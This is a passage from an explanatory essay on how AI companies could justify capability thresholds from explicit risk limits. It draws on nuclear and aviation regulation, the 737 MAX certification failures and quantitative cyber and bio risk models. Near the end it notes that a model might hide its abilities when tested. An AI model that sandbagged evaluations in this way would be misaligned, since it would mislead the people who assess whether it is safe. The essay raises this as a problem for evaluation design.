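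In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. US power reactors had by then run for a combined total of roughly 450 years. If the study's estimate had been right, the chance of a meltdown in that time would have been only about 2%. The accident was a good reason to doubt the estimate, although one accident can't prove it wrong.

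The study's method was still useful to engineers for finding a reactor's weaknesses, though less useful for telling the public how safe the reactor was. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

### A thousandth of everyday risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been licensing reactors without an official statement of how safe they should be. After the Three Mile Island accident, it drafted one, invited comments, and tried it out for several years before adopting its safety goals in 1986. Broadly, it wanted a nuclear power station not to add significantly to the risks that people living nearby already faced, and to pose no greater risk to society than other practical ways of generating electricity.

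The NRC turned the first aim into numbers. For people living near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Using the approximate US death rates of the time:

- accidents: 5 in 10,000 a year × 0.1% = 1 in 2 million
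- cancer: 2 in 1,000 a year × 0.1% = 1 in 500,000

The British limit of 1 in 10,000 is a maximum for any plant, while these far stricter-looking figures are the NRC's aims for its regulations as a whole. The NRC's goals are closer in purpose to the broadly acceptable level.

Tying the limit to everyday risk makes "not significant" easy to understand, but 0.1% is still a choice, and a critic could argue for 1% or 0.01% using the same facts. Accidental deaths per person have also risen in the US since 1986, largely because of drug overdoses. Taken literally, the formula would now allow more risk from reactors, though overdoses are no reason to accept it. The numerical goals also cover only deaths, so they leave out the loss of homes and land. After an accident like Chernobyl, which happened a few months before the NRC adopted the goals, many people would consider those losses a large part of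 the harm.

### What could outsiders challenge?

| | Aviation limit | British limit for the public | US nuclear safety goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated derivation | Accident rate, share due to systems, 100 failure conditions | A tenth of the workers' limit, compared with traffic deaths | 0.1% of everyday risk |
| Named authority | FAA and its European counterpart | HSE, with the final choice left to Parliament and the public | The NRC's commissioners |
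| Public record | Published guidance, but manufacturers' own analyses are mostly private | Two inquiries and the published comments | Drafts, public comments and the final policy |
| Accident data | Plentiful | Plentiful for injuries at work, scarce for nuclear accidents | Scarce |

Accident data can show that an industry is exceeding a risk limit, or that the calculations used to demonstrate compliance are unreliable, but they can't show that the limit is morally wrong. Aviation has by far the best data, because airlines fly so much and investigators can usually establish why an aircraft crashed. The harm from radiation is much harder to measure. HSE acknowledges that even a serious nuclear accident might cause a rise in cancer too small to detect among the many cases that would have occurred anyway.

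When data are scarce, the other ways of contesting a limit matter more. Barnes could argue that 1 in 10,000 was too lax without a nuclear disaster as evidence, because HSE had published the figure with its reasons and had to answer questions about it. Similarly, the Lewis group found the flaws in the Reactor Safety Study before Three Mile Island because the published study included its working.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

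A sound limit gives little protection if a manufacturer puts a failure in the wrong class. The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a single sensor to detect when the nose was too high. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", not "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The classification raised the permitted failure rate from 1 in a billion per hour to 1 in 100,000 per hour, and meant that the rule against single failures causing a catastrophe didn't apply.

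The aircraft had flown well over half a million hours by the second crash, so two such failures were within the rate allowed for a major failure. The crashes disproved Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to a sensor failure, but not its estimate of how often the sensor would fail.

Boeing had evidence against that assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that Boeing hadn't told the FAA. Accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests hadn't reproduced the many alarms that a failed sensor would set off in the cockpit. Boeing later gave MCAS about four times as much power to move the tail, and some of the FAA's specialists didn't know about the change.

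The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. There is a good case for delegation, since the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check everything and the manufacturer's staff know the aircraft best. But these employees had to question the assumptions of the company that paid them. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so its staff lacked a clear view of the whole system. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training.

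After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public learned of the estimate only in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. If the FAA had published it immediately, airlines, pilots and passengers could have argued that the risk was too high to wait for a repair.

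Because Congress changed the law in 2020, the FAA issued guidance in 2024 asking manufacturers to document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots are likely to respond. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to prevent a disaster should justify this with experience from real flights and suitable tests. If it can't verify a critical assumption, it should use a larger safety margin or show that its conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. The FAA still doesn't think anyone can reliably calculate how often pilots will make mistakes, so the kind of assumption that failed on the MAX remains a matter of judgement.

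## How could AI thresholds be better justified?

A company could justify a capability threshold by first stating how much harm it is willing to risk, then showing how capable a model can become before the risk exceeds that limit. Koessler and colleagues proposed this order in 2024. The calculation is easy, but its inputs are mostly poor, and estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of ten or more. A threshold derived this way would still be much easier to challenge than those in current policies, because critics could see which number to dispute.

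### Starting from the harm

Under the proposal, someone first sets a risk threshold. The company then builds a *risk model*, which lays out the ways an AI model's abilities could lead to harm and estimates how likely each one is. Finally, the company uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its AI models against it in the usual way.

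Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimates to inform the capability threshold but not determine it. A company could keep a threshold that looks too lax given the estimates if it had good reason to distrust them, or if the capability brought large benefits. That is sensible while the estimates are so rough, but it also gives a company an excuse to ignore any estimate it dislikes.

Measuring harm in deaths or dollars lets a company compare different dangers. At present, it might be tolerating a hundred times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons without knowing it.

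Setting the limit also means deciding what counts towards it. US regulators used to allow a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. An AI company with separate limits for biology and cyber would need to say what they add up to. It would also need to choose the period the limits cover. A year is convenient, but a terrorist group might take several years to build a weapon with a model's help.

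The limit should also be set as an absolute increase in harm rather than a percentage. As Koessler and colleagues point out, 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

### How much uplift would a limit allow?

The derivation might go as follows for a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon. All the numbers are made up.

added deaths a year = attempts × baseline success × (uplift − 1) × deaths per success × share of attempts not blocked

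"Baseline success" is an attacker's chance of succeeding without the model. The formula uses uplift minus 1 because an uplift of 1 means the model makes no difference. With 2 attempts a year, a baseline success of 0.001, 10,000 deaths per success and no safeguards, the added deaths come to 20 × (uplift − 1) a year. A limit of 20 added deaths a year would therefore allow an uplift of up to 2.

| Change to the example | Largest uplift within the limit |
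|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Baseline success is ten times higher | 1.1 |
| Safeguards block 90% of attempts | 11 |
| Safeguards block 90% of requests, but each attacker can try ten times | About 2.5 |
| No safeguards, and the model doubles the number of attempts | 1 |

As in the water-supply example, a mistake about the world outside the model can make the threshold far too lax. The last row shows a gap in the formula, which assumes that the model doesn't lead anyone new to attempt an attack. A model that doubles the number of attempts uses up the whole limit, even if it makes no attacker more competent.

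A limit of 20 deaths a year would let the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people rise from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250, which many people would find appalling. Some regulators address this by setting much stricter limits for larger accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the permitted probability falls with the square of the number of deaths, from 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths to 1 in 100 billion for 10,000. The added risk in the attack example is about 200 million times the Dutch limit for 10,000 deaths.

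Copying a limit from another industry wouldn't be enough to justify an AI threshold. Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A company would have to give its own reasons for its threshold, and it should state the chance of a very large disaster separately from the average number of deaths.

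A company may also be unable to measure the uplift that its limit allows. In the large laboratory trial from 2025, the pooled interval for uplift ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so even that trial couldn't show that uplift was below 2. To show that uplift is below 1.1, a company would need roughly 850 people in each group, even if half the control group succeeded and the model made no difference. If the honest derivation gives a limit of 1.1, the company can't realistically use a trial to show that its model is under the limit, so it has to rely on safeguards.

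### What have quantitative risk models found?

The most developed attempts to fill in such formulas come from SaferAI, the organisation that scored the twelve company policies. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method intended to support claims such as "if a model scores above X on this test, expected damage will probably exceed $1 billion a year". Such a claim is falsifiable, because if a predicted tenfold increase in cybercrime doesn't happen, something in the risk model needs fixing.

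SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For each kind, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage each successful attack does. They broke the chance of success down into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers.

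For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, the researchers asked 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate how AI would change these numbers, and nine agreed. For each number, an expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates for this one scenario, because the researchers asked about ten factors at five levels of AI ability.

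That was too much work to repeat eight times, so for the other scenarios SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts and had one human specialist check the answers. SaferAI then repeatedly drew random values from all the estimated ranges to get a distribution for the total damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage, but there are several reasons to treat the estimates with caution. In the only scenario that both Claude and human experts estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third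 of the figure without it. In the other two scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the risk partly because Claude tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline ones, which lowered the average.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also left out safeguards, on the grounds that determined attackers could get around them. A company would need to account for safeguards before using the results to decide whether a model was safe to release.

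In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply a model's expected harm by a number that reflects how the company releases it. The number is 1 for ordinary public access, below 1 for restricted access and potentially above 1 for downloadable weights. They estimated that public access to a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of cyber damage a year. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

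These figures are much less reliable than they look. They assume cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, but the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues chose the access factors themselves without citing evidence. Nearly three quarters of the added damage comes from phishing and other common crimes, where defenders can also use AI. If defensive AI prevented 75% of that damage, the total would drop to about $31 billion. The $1 billion benchmark also comes from state laws about single incidents, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in damage holds across the whole range of cybercrime costs, but it does little to establish whether $1 billion is the right limit.

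They didn't derive their proposed capability threshold from the harm estimate. The threshold would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network with a budget of 100 million tokens. They set it there because no model had completed the attack before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The threshold is clear and easy to test, but a first success marks a gain in ability, and nothing in the calculation shows that risk becomes intolerable at that point.

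The statistical rule they propose also amounts to counting any success as crossing the threshold. A company would fix the number of attempts in advance, and the model would cross the threshold if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate were above zero. A single success always meets that condition. With 1 success in 10 attempts, for example, the lower end is about 0.25%. This may be a good rule for an early warning, but a company that wanted protection against a lucky run would have to require the lower end to exceed a higher rate, such as 5%, and justify that choice.

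For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each one. Most tests of AI models concern planning and parts of the biology, and there are no agreed tests for turning a biological agent into a usable weapon or spreading it.

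The multiplication can still be useful without a complete set of numbers. If novices currently get through the planning stage 20% of the time, a model that helps only with planning can raise their overall chance of success by a factor of five at most. A company that claims a small uplift because its model "only helps with planning" would have to show that most novices already get through that stage without it.

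A company also needs a way to estimate risk from a trial result. Murray and colleagues describe an attempt to do this by Luca Righetti and John Halstead. Righetti and Halstead start from a hypothetical result, such as a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimate how much this would raise the chance of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic. Readers would need a calculation like this to judge Anthropic's cut-offs of 2.8 and 5.

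In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend building these risk models as *Bayesian networks*, diagrams of linked probabilities that update when new evidence arrives. They use phishing as their example and don't propose a final threshold, but they argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. Few companies have tried quantitative thresholds. One is Magic, whose thresholds include a model making it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

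### Who should choose the limit?

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, because the public bears much of the risk while the company makes the money. They think companies should set their own thresholds until regulators do.

The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues preferred that thresholds be set by panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. This option scored an average of 1.08 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Thresholds set by governments alone scored −0.42, and those set by companies alone scored −1.43. Letting companies set them for now and governments later scored −1.03. The experts were also very worried about conflicts of interest in the process, a concern that scored 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey.

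They were much less sure how to choose the number. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each scored around 0.6 as a basis for risk thresholds. Using the risks people accept in daily life, as British and US nuclear regulators did, scored almost zero.

The survey included the central idea of Koessler and colleagues' proposal, that companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. It got mild support overall, at 0.54. Participants from the private sector averaged −0.08, and everyone else 0.70. The private-sector group was small, and the survey is now two years old, but the result suggests that the people who would have to derive the thresholds are the least keen on the idea. They may know better than others how bad the estimates are, or they may not want to be tied to a number, or both.

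A panel and a government could reasonably divide the job. The panel's specialists would estimate how many attacks to expect, and the government would decide how many deaths to accept in return for a model's benefits.

### A model justification

Several practices from toxicology and engineering would transfer to AI even without good accident data. Regulators in those fields have stated their starting points, kept a separate margin for each source of uncertainty, answered public comments and published their disagreements. Fixing the cut-off before running a test and giving a reason for each revision do not require accident data either.

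Companies should copy the separate margins with some care. Three margins of 10 would reduce the allowed uplift in the worked example from 2 to 1.001, and every useful model would cross the threshold. Companies should be able to shrink a margin by collecting better evidence.

The UK government has suggested wording a threshold so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met it. This is a good test, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes it with approval. The following invented justification is meant to pass it and uses the numbers from the worked example.

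1. **Limit.** The model may add at most 20 expected deaths a year from biological attacks by novices. The government chose this figure after a public consultation. It accepts that this would double an existing risk, and it lists the benefits that it thinks are worth it.
2. **Estimates.** Novices make 2 serious attempts a year, 1 in 1,000 succeeds, and a success kills 10,000 people. The company gives a range and a source for each number.
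3. **Margins.** The company doubles the number of attempts to 4, because the police may not know about every plot. This lowers the allowed uplift from 2 to 1.5. It also doubles any added uplift that it measures, because real attackers have more time than volunteers. A trial therefore has to show an uplift below 1.25.
4. **Test cut-off.** The company registers its trial with an outside body before starting. If the top of the 95% interval is 1.25 or higher, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold.
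5. **Safeguards.** The higher the interval goes, the more the safeguards have to stop. If the top is 3.5, the company assumes a true uplift of 6, and its safeguards must stop at least 90% of attackers, counting repeated tries.
6. **Disagreement.** Two of the nine experts think the model will also tempt more people to try, which would make the allowed uplift too high. The company prints their argument and its answer, and replies to the main points in the public comments.
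7. **Review.** The estimates expire after a year. An outside panel can reopen the limit at any time, and has to do so if it finds evidence of more than 4 attempts a year. Whenever the company changes a number, it gives the reason and reports how its latest model would have done under the old one.

Different people could contest different parts of this. A member of the public could object to the 20 deaths, a police officer to the 2 attempts and a statistician to the trial. If the police officer showed that there were 20 attempts a year, the same calculation and margin would lower the allowed uplift from 1.5 to 1.05.

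Even if the model made no difference, a company would need about 150 people in each group to get under the 1.25 cut-off, assuming half the control group succeeded. It would need about 2,200 in each group if the tasks were as hard as the core sequence in the 2025 laboratory trial, which only about 7% of the control group completed. Many companies would sensibly skip the trial and assume that their model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already done in biology. Under the fifth item, they would still have to say how strong the safeguards needed to be, and they would have to assume a high uplift if they hadn't measured one.

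### Where do the comparisons with chemicals and aircraft break down?

The most important difference is probably that attackers adapt. Criminals will look for the weakest filter, whereas cracks in a wing don't form in response to how it is inspected. If a filter blocks 99% of requests for nine phrasings of a dangerous request and 50% for a tenth, about 6% of requests will get through when attackers choose phrasings at random. Once attackers share what works, they will all use the tenth and half will get through. A company should therefore base its estimate of the share blocked on the weakest route that skilled testers can find, and assume that a weaker one exists.

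Adaptation also makes estimates go out of date. Murray and colleagues note that their risk models will need constant replacement, and that ransomware groups change their methods from year to year. An aircraft regulator can use the same failure rate for a part for decades, but an AI company has to keep updating its estimate of the number of attackers, which is why the estimates in the model justification expire.

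AI also lacks an accident record. Stelling and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries gradually became safer by learning from accidents, which isn't an acceptable way to learn about engineered pandemics. Even fifty years without a biological attack that kills 10,000 people would be compatible with nearly 600 expected deaths a year, far more than the baseline of 20 assumed in the worked example.

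Cybercrime is far more common, but the data may still not settle arguments about it. The $68 billion that Anterola and colleagues estimated is about 14% of their figure for all cybercrime, and the top of their range for that figure is ten times the bottom. An increase of $68 billion could therefore happen without showing up in the totals. Companies and governments would do better to check the parts of the formula, for example by counting how many break-ins involved AI and how far the attackers got.

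Risk models also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. Toxicologists have some protection against this, because a rat may fall ill whether or not they predicted how the chemical would harm it. The nearest equivalent for AI is to let testers search for dangers without a list, but most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored close to zero on commitments to find unknown risks. A company could also reserve part of its limit for routes to harm that it hasn't identified. If it reserved 10 of the 20 deaths, the allowed uplift in the basic example would fall from 2 to 1.5. The choice of half would be arbitrary, like the aviation regulators' assumption of 100 failure conditions, but anyone could see it and argue for a larger reserve.

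Unlike a chemical, an AI model might also behave differently because someone is testing it. If a model hides its abilities, its score will be misleading, so registering the cut-off in advance won't help much.

A fair objection is that all of this makes guesses look scientific. A company that announces an allowed uplift of 1.25 may sound as though it has good evidence for that number, even though a different panel of experts might have produced 1.02 or 4. US nuclear regulators had to disown a published estimate of reactor risk for a similar reason. To make it harder for a company to steer the estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest having a separate group of assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that no group estimates the total.

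But a company that writes "significant" instead of a number is guessing too, and readers can't tell what it guessed. Publishing ranges is more honest than publishing single figures. The numbers are good enough to identify what a threshold mostly depends on, such as the baseline success rate, and therefore what somebody should study, but not to prove that a model is safe. The surveyed experts were evenly split on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release.

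The last objection is that a detailed justification could help attackers. In the model justification, that danger comes mainly from the estimates. The company could publish the overall success rate and its range while keeping the individual steps of an attack secret.

The company probably doesn't know the number of attempts. Koessler and colleagues note that companies understand their models, while governments have the intelligence about who wants to do harm. Neither can complete the formula alone. An outside panel with security clearance could see both sets of information, check the calculation and publish whether it agreed with the result. It would take a law to make a company act on the panel's findings. Anterola and colleagues conclude that outsiders could already verify much of a common threshold for cyber risk, but that no existing body has the power to enforce one.
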